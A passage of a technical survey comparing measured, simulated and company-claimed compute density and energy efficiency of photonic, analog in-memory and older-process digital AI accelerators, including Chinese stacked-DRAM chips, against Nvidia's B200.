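The IBM chips all use 14 nm logic, which doesn't count as a mature node. The resistive-memory and NOR flash chips in the comparison do use mature nodes, and their compute densities are 1/200 and 1/32 of the B200's. Le Gallo and colleagues list three more chips on older processes:

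| Chip | Process | Precision of inputs and weights | TOPS/mm², whole chip | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | 40 nm | 8-bit, 8-bit | 0.026 | 20.5 |
| Resistive | 22 nm | 8-bit, 8-bit | 0.0056 | 15.6 |
| Resistive | 130 nm | 4-bit, analog | 0.0047 | 16 |

The process is only part of the reason for these low densities. Chips that store each bit of a weight in a separate cell can drive only a few rows at a time, sometimes as few as four, because driving more makes errors in the most significant bits too large. Designs with analog weights often share slow ADCs among many columns. A better design on the same process could reach a higher density, but nobody has shown how much higher with a working chip of this kind.

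The analog chips compare better on efficiency. Three of the five reach 16 to 21 TOPS/W and a fourth reaches 15.6, against 4.5 for the B200. The analog figures cover only matrix products. If they fell by the same proportion as the 34-tile chip's did between tile and system, they would be between 5 and 7 TOPS/W.

*Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (Natalino, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, was more favourable on density, placing analog electronic and photonic devices above GPUs in operations per square millimetre. Its figures for analog electronics came from simulations of three proposed designs, PUMA, ISAAC and 3D-aCortex. Natalino and colleagues caution that the reported advantages rest on proof-of-concept demonstrations.

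### What companies claim

Two American start-ups report much better numbers for their newest products, but these are company claims and not independent measurements:

| Chip | Process | Weights per mm² | TOPS/mm² | TOPS/W | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100 (company claim) | 16 nm | reloads its weights | about 30 | 40 for the cores, 24 for the card | same accuracy as 8-bit digital |
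| Mythic, next generation (company claim) | – | – | – | 120 | – |

EnCharge AI's *EN100* describes a laptop card that delivers more than 200 TOPS at up to 8.25 W. The card's arrays add charge on capacitors, like those that Chen, Stouraiti and Verma simulated. In *The 1000X Play for 2035*, Gopalakrishnan, EnCharge's chief technology officer, argues that phase-change, resistive and flash arrays need costly special manufacturing steps and that capacitors need none. That would matter to a manufacturer limited to ordinary production lines, though EnCharge's own chip uses a 16 nm process. His slides give 150 TOPS/W for the arithmetic alone, almost four times the figure for the cores and about six times that for the card.

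GamesBeat reports a density of 30 TOPS/mm², which probably covers only the arrays, because at that density the card's 200 TOPS would need only 7 mm² of silicon. Le Gallo and colleagues report that an earlier 16 nm chip by a group including Verma reached 2.67 TOPS/mm² with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, each multiplication would take about four times as much work, so the chip's density would fall to about 0.7 TOPS/mm².

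If EnCharge's throughput figure is correct and refers to 8-bit arithmetic, 23 cards would match the throughput of one B200 while using about 190 W, a fifth of its power. But each card reads its memory at 68 GB/s, so 23 cards would total 1.6 TB/s, compared with the B200's 8 TB/s. The chip doesn't keep its weights in place, so memory speed would limit it on large models much sooner than it would limit a GPU.

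Mythic (2025) claims 120 TOPS/W, or 17 femtojoules per MAC, and 100 times the energy efficiency of the best GPUs when memory transfers are included. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) attributes the 120 TOPS/W to Mythic's next generation of chips, which will use a different flash cell. The 2022 chip reached 5.2 TOPS/W, so the new design would have to be 23 times as efficient. The B200 GPU uses about 440 femtojoules per MAC at its peak, which is 26 times Mythic's figure, although Mythic claims that GPUs use 1,000 times as much energy per MAC as its chips.

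### Peking University's solvers

The Chinese analog chip reported to be 1,000 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 is a different kind of machine. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit built at Peking University that inverts matrices, finding the unknown *x* in *Ax* = *b*. The team expects to reach the factor of 1,000 after future improvements (Peking University, 2025).

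The solver reaches high precision by repetition. An analog circuit produces a rough solution *x*, the system calculates how far *Ax* is from *b*, and the circuit then solves for the correction. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review whose in-memory computing section was co-written by Zhong Sun of the Peking group, attributes the precision to this refinement and to splitting numbers into slices. Refinement works because checking a solution takes only a matrix product, which is much easier than solving the equation. It doesn't help neural networks, which need the product itself, because checking a product takes as much work as computing it.

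Two later chips also have reported speedups on particular tasks. Soha's *Trung Quốc phát triển chip analogue nhanh gấp 1.000 lần* reports that Sun's group factored large tables of user ratings 12 times as fast as advanced digital processors, with more than 200 times the energy efficiency. Chik's (2026) *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* describes another chip from the university, which models the brain's surface and was compared with Nvidia's A100. This chip measures 0.28 mm² and uses a 40 nm process, according to Ekonomim's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışabilen çip geliştirdi*. Its advantage over specialised digital chips on a related calculation was only 4 to 36 times, which suggests that the GPU was poorly suited to the work. None of these ratios converts into TOPS per square millimetre for a general matrix product.

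## Simulated accelerators running transformers

Nobody has built a photonic or analog system that matches one modern GPU on general matrix products. Lightmatter's processor delivers about 1/34 of a B200's throughput, and the measured analog memory chips deliver less. Researchers therefore have to simulate larger machines to estimate their performance. The most relevant simulations run parts of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which alternates attention with layers whose weights are fixed.

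### What SimPhony counts

SimPhony simulates chips that combine optics and electronics. According to Zhu and colleagues, whose group developed it, the user specifies the devices in an optical core, and SimPhony cuts a large matrix product into pieces that fit the core. It then schedules the pieces over the available colours, time steps and cores.

SimPhony calculates laser power from a link budget for the worst optical path and counts the energy used by every modulator, amplifier and converter. It also tracks each transfer between external memory, the on-chip buffers and the core, and estimates area from a layout that includes the electronics.

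The simulation covers much more than the figures for bare optical cores do, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that simulators of this kind represent heat leakage between devices, manufacturing variation and wavelength drift only approximately. Drift matters because their test uses twelve wavelengths. A silicon ring's wavelength shifts by about 0.1 nm per degree, according to Jahannia and colleagues, so a difference of 5 °C across a chip moves a ring by 0.5 nm, more than half the spacing in a design with channels 0.8 nm apart.

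### Three designs, two tasks

Zhu and colleagues simulated three kinds of optical core, using eight 8 by 8 cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit numbers and a 5 GHz clock for each. The attention task multiplies four query vectors of 512 numbers by a matrix of 1,024 keys. Queries and keys are lists of numbers the network computes for each token, and their products determine how strongly one token influences another. The linear task sends four vectors through a fixed layer with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs. Both tasks take 2.1 million MACs, so any difference in the results comes from how often the matrix changes.

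| Design | How it holds the matrix | Attention task | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-multiplexed crossbar | Fast modulators, reset every cycle | Runs | Near the A100 on density and efficiency together, and more efficient than the B200 |
| Microring weight bank | Tuned rings | Runs | Converters, data movement and control limit its efficiency |
| MZI mesh | Phases of interferometers | Cannot run | The same overheads on the linear task |

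The crossbar multiplies by interference. Two modulators encode *x* and *y* in the amplitudes of two light beams, which meet in a coupler. One detector measures a power proportional to (*x* + *y*)² and the other a power proportional to (*x* − *y*)², and the difference between them is proportional to *xy*. If *x* is 0.5 and *y* is −0.4, the squares are 0.01 and 0.81. Their difference is −0.80, which is four times the product, −0.20.

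A microring weight bank represents numbers as light intensity, which can't be negative. It has to split each signed number into a positive and a negative part, so one multiplication becomes four. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes two to four times as much hardware and energy.

The A100 delivers 624 TOPS from 826 mm² and 400 W, or 0.76 TOPS/mm² and 1.6 TOPS/W. A photonic chip with the same density would need about 3.7 times as much area as a B200 for the same throughput, so the comparison with the A100 makes photonic chips look more competitive than they are with newer GPUs.

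The energy result depends heavily on the converters. If each colour carries one element of a dot product, an 8 by 8 core encodes 192 numbers per cycle and performs 768 MACs, so each DAC conversion serves only four MACs. An 8-bit DAC that draws 50 mW at 14 billion samples a second, the figure used in another simulated design, uses 3.6 picojoules per conversion. The DACs alone would use 0.9 picojoules per MAC, twice the B200's total. To use less energy than the B200, the cores have to share their inputs or use much more efficient DACs.

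When Zhu and colleagues varied the settings, DACs and modulators still used the most energy, ahead of the laser and memory traffic. Larger cores and more wavelengths improved efficiency. Raising the clock speed brought diminishing gains, and higher precision reduced efficiency steeply.

Both tasks are also tiny. The simulated machine performs up to 6,144 MACs per cycle, so it could finish either one in about 70 nanoseconds. Generating a single token with a 7-billion-weight language model takes more than 3,000 times as many MACs. The test doesn't show how the design would handle the memory traffic of such a model.

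The GPU figures in the comparison are the vendor's peak throughput and full die area. Peak throughput favours the GPU because real workloads don't reach it, but full die area counts against the GPU because it includes caches, links and control circuits that a small simulated chip doesn't need. Members of the same group also designed the winning crossbar, Lightening-Transformer. These issues don't make the result wrong, but independent simulations would strengthen it.

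### Why a mesh cannot keep up with attention

An ordinary processor needs 1.5 milliseconds to compute the phases for a 12 by 12 matrix, which is 7.5 million cycles of the simulation's 5 GHz clock. The key matrix in the attention task contains about 3,700 blocks of that size, so computing the phases for all of them one after another would take more than five seconds.

Faster processors would shorten the wait, but factoring each matrix would still take more arithmetic than the mesh saves. Factoring an *N* by *N* matrix takes roughly 10*N*³ MACs, while multiplying it by one vector takes only *N*². A 12 by 12 mesh would therefore have to reuse each matrix for about 120 vectors before it saved any arithmetic, and the attention task supplies only four per matrix.

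The phase shifters then take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to settle in compact designs. At 5 GHz, the accelerator waits 50 to 50,000 cycles to do four cycles of work.

Generating text doesn't require rewriting the whole key matrix for each token, because the keys of earlier tokens stay the same and each new token adds one row. Hardware that can write a single row could keep a conversation's keys in place and reuse them for every later token. Microrings and memory cells allow this in principle, but a mesh doesn't, because changing one row of the matrix alters most of the mesh's phases.

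### Training rewrites everything

Training has the same problem on a larger scale. The chip runs the network forwards, sends the errors backwards through the transposed weight matrices, and then multiplies each layer's inputs by its errors to compute how much to change each weight. As in attention, both matrices in this last multiplication are new at every step, and the weights change too.

Slow memory writes are one obstacle. Jahannia and colleagues give a write time of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for a phase-change cell in a photonic core, while the inputs can change at gigahertz rates.

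These cells also wear out. The same group gives their endurance as one million to 100 million writes. For resistive memory, Trejo Pizzo's *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2025) lists one million to a billion writes for hafnium oxide, which he considers the easiest material to add to an ordinary chip process, and up to a trillion for tantalum oxide. If a chip reloaded its arrays every microsecond to run attention, a cell rated for 100 million writes would last 100 seconds, and one rated for a trillion would last less than 12 days.

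Training with the weights in place wears the cells less, because each cell changes at most once per step. But a run of a million steps would still wear out the weakest cells.

Precision is the third difficulty. An 8-bit weight changes in steps of 1/256 of its range, and a single training update is often much smaller than that. An array that rounded each update to the nearest step would lose most of them. Digital training avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of every weight, and an analog chip would need such a copy in ordinary memory. The controller could then rewrite a cell only when the accumulated change reached a full step. This would also reduce wear, but updating the copy would bring back some of the memory traffic that analog computing is supposed to remove.

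### Keeping thousands of small cores busy

Jahannia and colleagues argue that light can pass through a core no larger than 4 by 4. If so, a useful machine needs thousands of cores. To estimate how much of that hardware would sit idle, they adapted a simulator that tracks every clock cycle of a digital array and ran four networks on 64 to 1,024 simulated cores, arranged in grids of different shapes. Each core kept its weights in place while the inputs streamed through.

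The shape of the grid affected performance more than its size did. On 512 cores, the game-playing network AlphaGo Zero used 87% of the hardware in a 16 by 32 grid but only 14% in a single line of 512. The line took six times as many cycles. It also read weights from memory 18 times as often, because cores in a long line share little data.

Idle cores waste more energy in a photonic machine than in a digital one, because digital circuits can switch off when unused, while the laser stays on for the whole calculation. A photonic machine running at half capacity therefore uses about twice as much laser energy for the same job as it would at full capacity.

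Adding cores also brought diminishing returns. An eightfold increase, from 128 to 1,024 cores, made the image network GoogLeNet run 4.8 times as fast, while utilization fell from 85% to 52%. Over the same range, AlphaGo Zero achieved 78% of the ideal speedup and MobileNet 42%.

The researchers attribute the difference to how uniform the layers are. This suggests that a transformer, whose layers are large and nearly identical, would use a tiled machine better than GoogLeNet does. They didn't simulate a transformer, though, and cores with fixed weights couldn't compute its attention products.

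The results are also optimistic because the simulation assumes ideal links with a constant delay between cores and simplifies the path to memory. A real machine would have to regenerate the signal at each boundary between cores. The largest simulated system has 16,384 multipliers, as many as one of the four cores in Lightmatter's processor.

Jahannia and colleagues also compare their photonic design with a digital array based on a published 28 nm chip. They report up to 11.3 times the throughput for the photonic design at the same clock rate, but they don't match the two designs by area, so this isn't a comparison of density. With idle time included, the photonic design reaches 18.5 TOPS/W on AlphaGo Zero and the digital array reaches 17.8. Both reach 15.4 on MobileNet. A photonic chip that is only as efficient as a digital chip on a mature process must be faster or smaller to have an advantage.

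### Two projected densities

The more optimistic of the two projections is for the ring-based chip that repeats its weights in a cyclic pattern. In *A Hardware-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculate 4.85 TOPS/mm² for a 48 by 48 core at 10 GHz, 1.7 times the B200's density. The chip they built was 4 by 4, used heaters, and took 12,500 inputs a second on each channel, 1/800,000 of the projected rate, with 4-bit inputs and 6-bit weights.

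A 48 by 48 core at 10 GHz performs 46 TOPS, so the projection implies an area of 9.5 mm². With the component areas that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann's group assumes, the lasers, modulators, detectors and converters for 48 channels would take up 22 mm², and the rings another 2 mm². The density would be 1.9 TOPS/mm² without counting memory, and even lower for 8-bit inputs.

Ning and colleagues calculate that 48 colours at 6-bit precision require rings with a quality factor of 249,000. The quality factor is the frequency of the light divided by the width of the band that the ring responds to, so this band would be about 0.8 GHz wide. The rings that hold the weights can have such a narrow band because they change slowly. If the rings that steer the light to the detectors also needed a band this narrow, they would block most of a 10 GHz signal.

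A proposed extension would send four groups of colours through each ring. This would quadruple the throughput but raise the density only to 5.48 TOPS/mm² in the paper's analysis (5.84 in the abstract). The area must therefore grow about 3.5 times, which means that most of it is taken up by the parts that feed in the signals.

*TeMPO* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) projects 1.2 TOPS/mm² for a chip that multiplies by interference, like the crossbar in the SimPhony test. The chip would have 36 cores, each 32 by 32, running at 5 GHz with 6-bit precision. It would deliver 369 TOPS on 321 mm², an area that includes 2 MB of shared memory. Each crossing stores charge on a capacitor for 60 cycles before an ADC reads it, which cuts readout energy to less than 5% of the total.

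Most of the density comes from a custom modulator. Its grating slows the light, so the light needs a shorter path. The modulator measures 250 by 25 µm, compared with 1,600 by 460 µm for the foundry's standard part. With standard parts throughout, the same chip would reach only 0.18 TOPS/mm². The researchers made the modulator and tested it at 100 MHz, but the projection assumes 5 GHz. At the tested speed, the density would be 0.02 TOPS/mm².

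The slow-light modulator also loses 6.4 dB of light, and the projected efficiency of 22.3 TOPS/W leaves out the laser. Zhang and colleagues' loss formula for TeMPO gives a loss of about 47 dB through a 32 by 32 core, 30 dB of it from splitting the light among 1,024 crossings. Their laser formula then gives a requirement of about 9 W of light per core, or 330 W for the whole chip, but their power analysis assumes a 100 mW laser.

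They point out that the 60-cycle charge storage would let the chip use 60 times less light, but with more noise. Even then, the chip would need 5.5 W of light, or about 28 W of electricity from a laser with 20% efficiency. Adding the 17.5 W used by the electronics lowers the efficiency to about 8 TOPS/W, which is still better than the B200's 4.5 but at lower precision.

### Analog arrays running a transformer

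*DARTH-PUM* (Wong, Feinberg and Ghose, 2026) simulated a chip that runs a transformer encoder, the part of a transformer that reads text without generating any. The chip has two kinds of resistive-memory array. Analog arrays multiply by fixed weights, and digital arrays perform logic operations inside the memory, one bit at a time. The simulation includes programming noise and wire resistance.

The researchers assigned the attention products to the digital arrays because the analog ones take more time and energy to rewrite. The analog arrays handle only the ordinary layers between the attention steps, so a chip of this kind needs digital hardware for much of a transformer's matrix arithmetic as well as for its other work.

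The chip spent 71% of its time on operations that aren't matrix products, such as normalising the outputs of a layer. Even if the matrix products took no time, the encoder would run only 1.4 times as fast. In the same study, an analog accelerator with specialised digital circuits for these operations ran the encoder faster.

The chip was still at least 40 times as fast as an analog accelerator that relied on an ordinary processor for everything else. Wong and colleagues also compared the chip with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a GPU for gaming PCs, at equal area. The chip was 11.8 times as fast and used 1/7.5 of the energy, on average across the encoder, a small image classifier and an encryption task.

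The chip's peak density can't explain that lead. It has 1,860 tiles on 257 mm², and the ADCs in each tile read two columns of 64 cells per nanosecond. If 8-bit inputs enter one bit at a time and each cell holds a full 8-bit weight, the analog arrays reach about 60 TOPS, or 0.23 TOPS/mm². That is 1/12 of the B200's density, and the simulation assumes a 15 nm process. The chip was compared with a real GPU running small tasks, which probably left most of the GPU's multipliers idle.

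Trejo Pizzo projects that his memristor chip would run language models with several thousand times a GPU's energy efficiency, but the chip exists only as equations and circuit models.

### Projected and measured density

| Design | Evidence | Clock | TOPS/mm² | Scaled to 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, 48 by 48 rings | Projected | 10 GHz | 4.85 | 0.49 |
| TeMPO, custom devices | Projected | 5 GHz | 1.2 | 0.23 |
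| TeMPO, standard foundry devices | Projected | 5 GHz | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Lightmatter's processor, photonic chips only | Measured | 1 GHz | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | Vendor's peak | about 2 GHz | 2.8 | – |

The projected densities of the ring design and TeMPO are 52 and 12 times that of Lightmatter's measured chip, mostly because the projections assume faster clocks. At 1 GHz, the ratios fall to about 5 and 2.4. Both projections also assume lower precision than Lightmatter's 16-bit format.

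With standard foundry parts, TeMPO's projected density at 1 GHz is lower than the density Lightmatter achieved, so the area models don't seem wildly optimistic. The higher projected densities depend on small modulators that run at 5 to 10 GHz with enough light, and neither group has demonstrated those modulators at that speed in a working core.

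## Digital accelerators made on older processes, from chips in service

A planner without advanced factories can't make a B200, but can use an old production line for either photonic or analog chips or ordinary digital ones. The useful comparison is therefore between photonic or analog chips and digital chips made on old processes. Digital AI chips of this kind have been in service for more than ten years, so their performance is well known.

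### Four chips on four processes

| Chip | Process | Area | 8-bit throughput | Power | TOPS/mm² | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 28 nm | at most 331 mm² | 92 TOPS | 75 W | at least 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Groq's first processor | 14 nm | 725 mm² | 750 TOPS | about 300 W | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (estimates) | 7 nm | about 1,330 mm² | about 1,560 TOPS | about 800 W | 1.2 | 2 |
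| Nvidia B200 | 4NP | about 1,600 mm² | 4,500 TOPS | 1,000 W | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Google built its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to run trained networks in its own data centres. Its engineers published the throughput and power but said only that the die was less than half the size of a 662 mm² Intel server processor. The figures for Huawei's 910C are outside estimates that assume two dies of about 665 mm² each and an 8-bit throughput twice the 16-bit one. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), customers have deployed more than 1,000 large systems built from the 910C, and its successor, the 950, is in large-scale commercial use.

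These are peak figures, as are those in most chip surveys. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas et al., 2025) also uses published peaks, usually plotting 8-bit or 16-bit throughput because most accelerators run trained networks best at those precisions.

Compute density roughly follows transistor density. The B200 has about ten times as many transistors per square millimetre as Nvidia's last 28 nm GPUs, and about ten times the TPU's compute density. The TPU was a conservative design, with multipliers that covered only about a quarter of the die and ran at 700 MHz, so a 28 nm chip with half its area in multipliers could reach roughly 0.6 TOPS/mm².

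The 2015 TPU has 3 to 60 times the compute density of the measured analog memory chips on 22 to 130 nm processes, which reach 0.005 to 0.087 TOPS/mm². It is also three times as dense as Lightmatter's processor, even counting only the area of the photonic chips. At 14 nm, Groq's whole chip has more than twice the density of IBM's 64-tile chip in that chip's faster mode and nine times its density in the accurate mode.

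The control chips in Lightmatter's photonic processor use an estimated 1,400 mm² of 12 nm silicon. A digital accelerator of the same area with Groq's compute density would deliver more than 1,400 TOPS, about 11 times the throughput of the complete photonic processor.

### What a finer process changes

A digital gate uses roughly *CV*² of energy each time it switches, where *C* is the capacitance of the gate and its wiring and *V* is the supply voltage. A finer process lowers *C* and usually *V*, and it fits more gates into the same area. A multiplier and its adders consist entirely of such gates, so they benefit fully from both the lower switching energy and the higher density.

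The sampling capacitor in an ADC is different, because thermal noise sets its minimum size. Setting the noise equal to the rounding error of a *b*-bit conversion gives

*C* = 12*kT* × 4^*b* / *V*²,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. The energy needed to charge it, *CV*², is then 12*kT* × 4^*b*. The voltage cancels out, so a finer process doesn't lower this minimum. At 8 bits the minimum is only about 3 fJ, and real ADCs use hundreds of times as much, so their comparators and logic still gain something from a finer process. Above about 10 bits, where thermal noise dominates, that gain shrinks. Optical parts hardly gain at all, so a finer process improves only the electronics around them.

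Published chips mostly fit this picture. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst, 2023) compares arrays built from static memory (SRAM), the ordinary on-chip memory of digital chips. It includes only designs that use weights of more than one bit and report results with half the data at zero. Finer processes made both analog and digital designs denser, but they improved energy efficiency in the digital designs and barely changed it in the analog ones. However, the survey included only three digital chips, and Shanbhag and Roy found that analog arrays were more efficient on finer processes, though they did not hold accuracy constant.

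An old process therefore handicaps a digital chip more than an analog one, so the case for analog is strongest on old processes. Its strength depends on how well digital circuits can do the same job at the same node.

### Digital arithmetic inside the memory

Digital in-memory computing keeps the weights in place, as analog arrays do, but adds with logic gates. A gate next to the memory cells multiplies one weight bit by one input bit, and a tree of adders sums the products of a whole column. Each input enters one or two bits at a time. This design needs no ADC, and its results are exact, but the adders take up area.

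Narayanan and colleagues include a digital 16 nm SRAM macro, presented at the ISSCC chip conference in 2026, in their comparison of analog chips. It delivers 1.69 TOPS/mm² and 62.8 TOPS/W with 8-bit inputs and weights. IBM's 64-tile phase-change chip, on a similar 14 nm process, reaches 0.40 TOPS/mm² at the speed that gave its published accuracy, and the flash prototype reaches 0.58. The digital macro is therefore three to four times as dense as these two analog chips and at least six times as efficient, with no analog error. The title of the macro's paper gives 444 TOPS/W, seven times the 8-bit figure, probably for a lower precision.

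The macro's 0.93 mm² excludes everything else a complete chip needs. Groq's processor reaches 1.0 TOPS/mm² over its whole die with more conventional circuits, so a digital chip can be dense without in-memory arithmetic.

Narayanan and colleagues also point out that the efficiency figure excludes the energy used to reload the weights. The macro holds 131,072 weights but has multipliers for only 1,024 at a time, so it needs 128 cycles, or about 170 nanoseconds, to use each weight once. A large model's weights then have to stream in from external memory. Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst assume in a later study that a memory read takes 3.7 picojoules per bit. At that rate, loading one 8-bit weight takes about 30 picojoules, while one MAC in the macro takes 0.032 picojoules. The macro would therefore have to use each weight for more than 900 inputs before the arithmetic used as much energy as the reloading.

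A long prompt or a large batch of users can provide that much reuse, but a single conversation generating one token at a time can't. The same problem affects analog arrays that keep their weights in SRAM, including EnCharge's.

Companies already sell digital in-memory chips. d-Matrix's *Corsair Product Brief* (2024) lists 2,400 TOPS of dense 8-bit arithmetic for a card with power inputs rated at 675 W, or at least 3.6 TOPS/W. The card reads its 2 GB of fast memory at 150 TB/s, about 19 times the B200's rate. The card uses a 6 nm process, so it is evidence that the approach works commercially, but not that it works on a mature node.

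### Where analog and digital cross

*Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) models analog and digital in-memory computing arrays on the same 28 nm process, estimating the area, delay and energy of every cell, adder and converter. For standard designs, the estimates came within about 20% of the figures for published 22 and 28 nm chips. The analog arrays take 8-bit inputs in four 2-bit slices, while the digital ones take them one bit at a time.

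The crossover in energy comes from the number of rows. Each ADC conversion serves a whole column, so its cost per MAC falls as the column gets longer, while a digital array needs about the same number of adders for every weight it adds. Their formulas give:

| Rows | ADC resolution | ADC energy per 8-bit MAC | Digital adder energy per 8-bit MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 bits | 410 fJ | 230 fJ |
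| 64 | 5 bits | 200 fJ | 240 fJ |
| 256 | 6 bits | 61 fJ | 240 fJ |
| 1,024 | 7 bits | 18 fJ | 240 fJ |

Other parts add roughly 20 to 60 fJ in both kinds of array. In the full model, digital arrays use less energy up to 64 by 64, and analog arrays use less above that size. If a newer process cut the adders' energy tenfold but did not change the ADCs' energy, the two kinds of array would use about the same energy even at 1,024 rows.

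The digital arrays had higher compute density at every size, so density has no such crossover. In a 1,024-row analog column, the voltage settles slowly and the ADC needs more steps, so a complete 8-bit product takes about 205 nanoseconds by the model's formulas. The adder tree in a digital column of the same length takes 32 nanoseconds. The analog column is smaller, but not by enough to offset being six times slower. By the same formulas, the 1,024-row digital array reaches about 1 TOPS/mm² at 28 nm, excluding any memory or control logic outside it. In their 2023 paper, the same three researchers had credited analog arrays with higher density, provided the arrays were large and fully used.

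They then ran four small networks, from a benchmark for battery-powered devices, on a simulated chip with a 256 KB cache. Digital arrays were again denser on average, and the two kinds used about the same energy. Fully connected layers, which are the most similar to a language model's layers, did badly on both kinds of array because the chip had to load new weights after every matrix-vector product. In a language model, processing many tokens together would make this loading less frequent.

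Published digital and analog chips at this node also appear similar in energy efficiency. Sun's group cites two digital designs at 28 nm that reach 27.4 and 36.5 TOPS/W with 8-bit numbers, and two analog designs that reach 37.0 TOPS/W at 28 nm and 21.4 TOPS/W at 22 nm. Not every team reported how many of its inputs were zero, so small differences between these figures mean little.

One analog macro is a clear exception. It is made on a 22 nm process, with 1,024 rows, 7-bit inputs and 2-bit weights, and has a reported efficiency of 1,540 TOPS/W and density of 12.1 TOPS/mm². Spreading each 8-bit weight over four columns would lower the density to about 3 TOPS/mm², still slightly above the B200's. But the model's accuracy rule would require a 12-bit ADC for this array, and the macro's converters are so small and fast that they almost certainly have far fewer bits. For networks that tolerate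 2-bit weights, this macro is the best evidence for analog on an old process.

Precision also affects whether digital or analog in-memory computing uses less energy. Rojkov and colleagues explain that the energy of digital in-memory arithmetic grows with the square of the precision, because more weight bits need more adders and more input bits need more cycles. The energy of the converters in analog arrays at least doubles with each added bit. They conclude that analog arrays are largely limited to 8 bits or fewer.

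*A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (2024) draws on an earlier estimate of energy per operation. It favours digital circuits at 1 to 2 bits, where the logic is very simple, analog circuits at 3 to 8 bits, and digital circuits again from 10 bits. It also reports better area efficiency for analog at 3 to 8 bits. Sun's group found the opposite at 8 bits, using a model that includes the time each conversion takes. Since most language models now run at 8 bits or fewer, the choice between analog and digital at an old node depends mainly on how large an array the software can keep fully used.

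### Logic stacked on memory

China's main digital response to the export controls is to stack DRAM, the dense memory that computers use for working data, on logic chips made with an older process. TrendForce (2025) reported that in late 2025 Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm processors. The chips are joined by hybrid bonding, the method IBM and Micron used for their flash prototype, which lets data cross the whole surface of the chip instead of only its edge.

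Chinese sources call 14 nm mature, although it is well below the 28 nm limit used here. Factories can make it without extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the claimed throughput as 120 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second). 3DTested gives the power as about 60 W and calls the design strictly hypothetical. How remarkable the claimed 2 TFLOPS/W is depends on the precision, which Wei didn't state. Groq's chip on the same node reaches 2.5 TOPS/W at 8 bits but only about 0.6 at 16 bits. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that Wei also discussed a supercomputer with 10²¹ operations per second, which would take more than 8 million chips of 120 TFLOPS.

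In July 2026 the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin, which Wei founded and runs, unveiled a product based on this design, the DF1000. TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) reports that the company claims 520 TFLOPS at 16 bits, memory bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s and an entirely domestic supply chain. The company said the chip was ready for mass production and expected to ship it by the end of 2026, but customers haven't yet tested it.

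| | DF1000 (company claim) | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 520 TOPS | 2,250 TOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Bytes read per 1,000 operations | 12.3 | 3.6 |

The DF1000 would have 23% of the B200's throughput but 80% of its memory bandwidth. When a language model writes text for a few users, its speed usually depends on how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, so the DF1000 could come close to a B200 on that task. Training depends more on arithmetic throughput, so matching one B200 would take four or five DF1000s.

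TrendForce gives neither the power nor the die area. At Groq's density, the claimed throughput would take 1,000 to 2,000 mm² of 14 nm logic, depending on whether the 8-bit or the 16-bit figure is the better guide. Even the smaller area is more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the product probably has several logic dies or a denser design than Groq's.

Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports the company's claim that its bonds are less than a micrometre apart and that stacking gives five times the bandwidth at the same capacity. The design also avoids high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside the processor in a B200. HBM is under export controls as well.

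Wei said that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers the yield and that the lack of advanced processes remains the ultimate limit on performance. According to TrendForce, the company's DF2000, with twice the throughput, is due in the last quarter of 2026. But City News Service's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) quotes Wei as expecting only to finish the next generation's design by the end of the year, so sales would come later.

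Other Chinese firms are following the same route with smaller chips. UDN's *陸企攻3D DRAM跨步 網易旗下謙合益邦自研四層產品成功回片* reports that NetEase-backed Qianhe Yibang has powered up a chip with four layers of DRAM on a logic layer. The chip's capacity is too small for training large models, and its yield and cooling are unproven in mass production. *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a similar chip for devices outside data centres.

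### The case for light and analog currents

Natalino and colleagues write in their survey that heat has kept GPU compute density from rising as fast as throughput, while the energy efficiency reported for some analog and photonic devices is two to three orders of magnitude better than GPUs'. They also note that a buyer would give up a GPU's ability to switch to another model within seconds, shut down idle units and detect its own errors, and that analog devices have no clear programming procedures or built-in error correction.

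Most of the reported energy advantage disappears when the digital circuit is also a bare array. Gopalakrishnan claims that EnCharge's capacitor arrays are 10 to 20 times better than digital circuits, including in-memory ones, but his figure of 150 TOPS/W at 16 nm is only 2.4 times that of the ISSCC macro on the same node. He projects 375 TOPS/W on a more advanced process, so capacitor arrays may gain more from shrinking than analog chips have so far.

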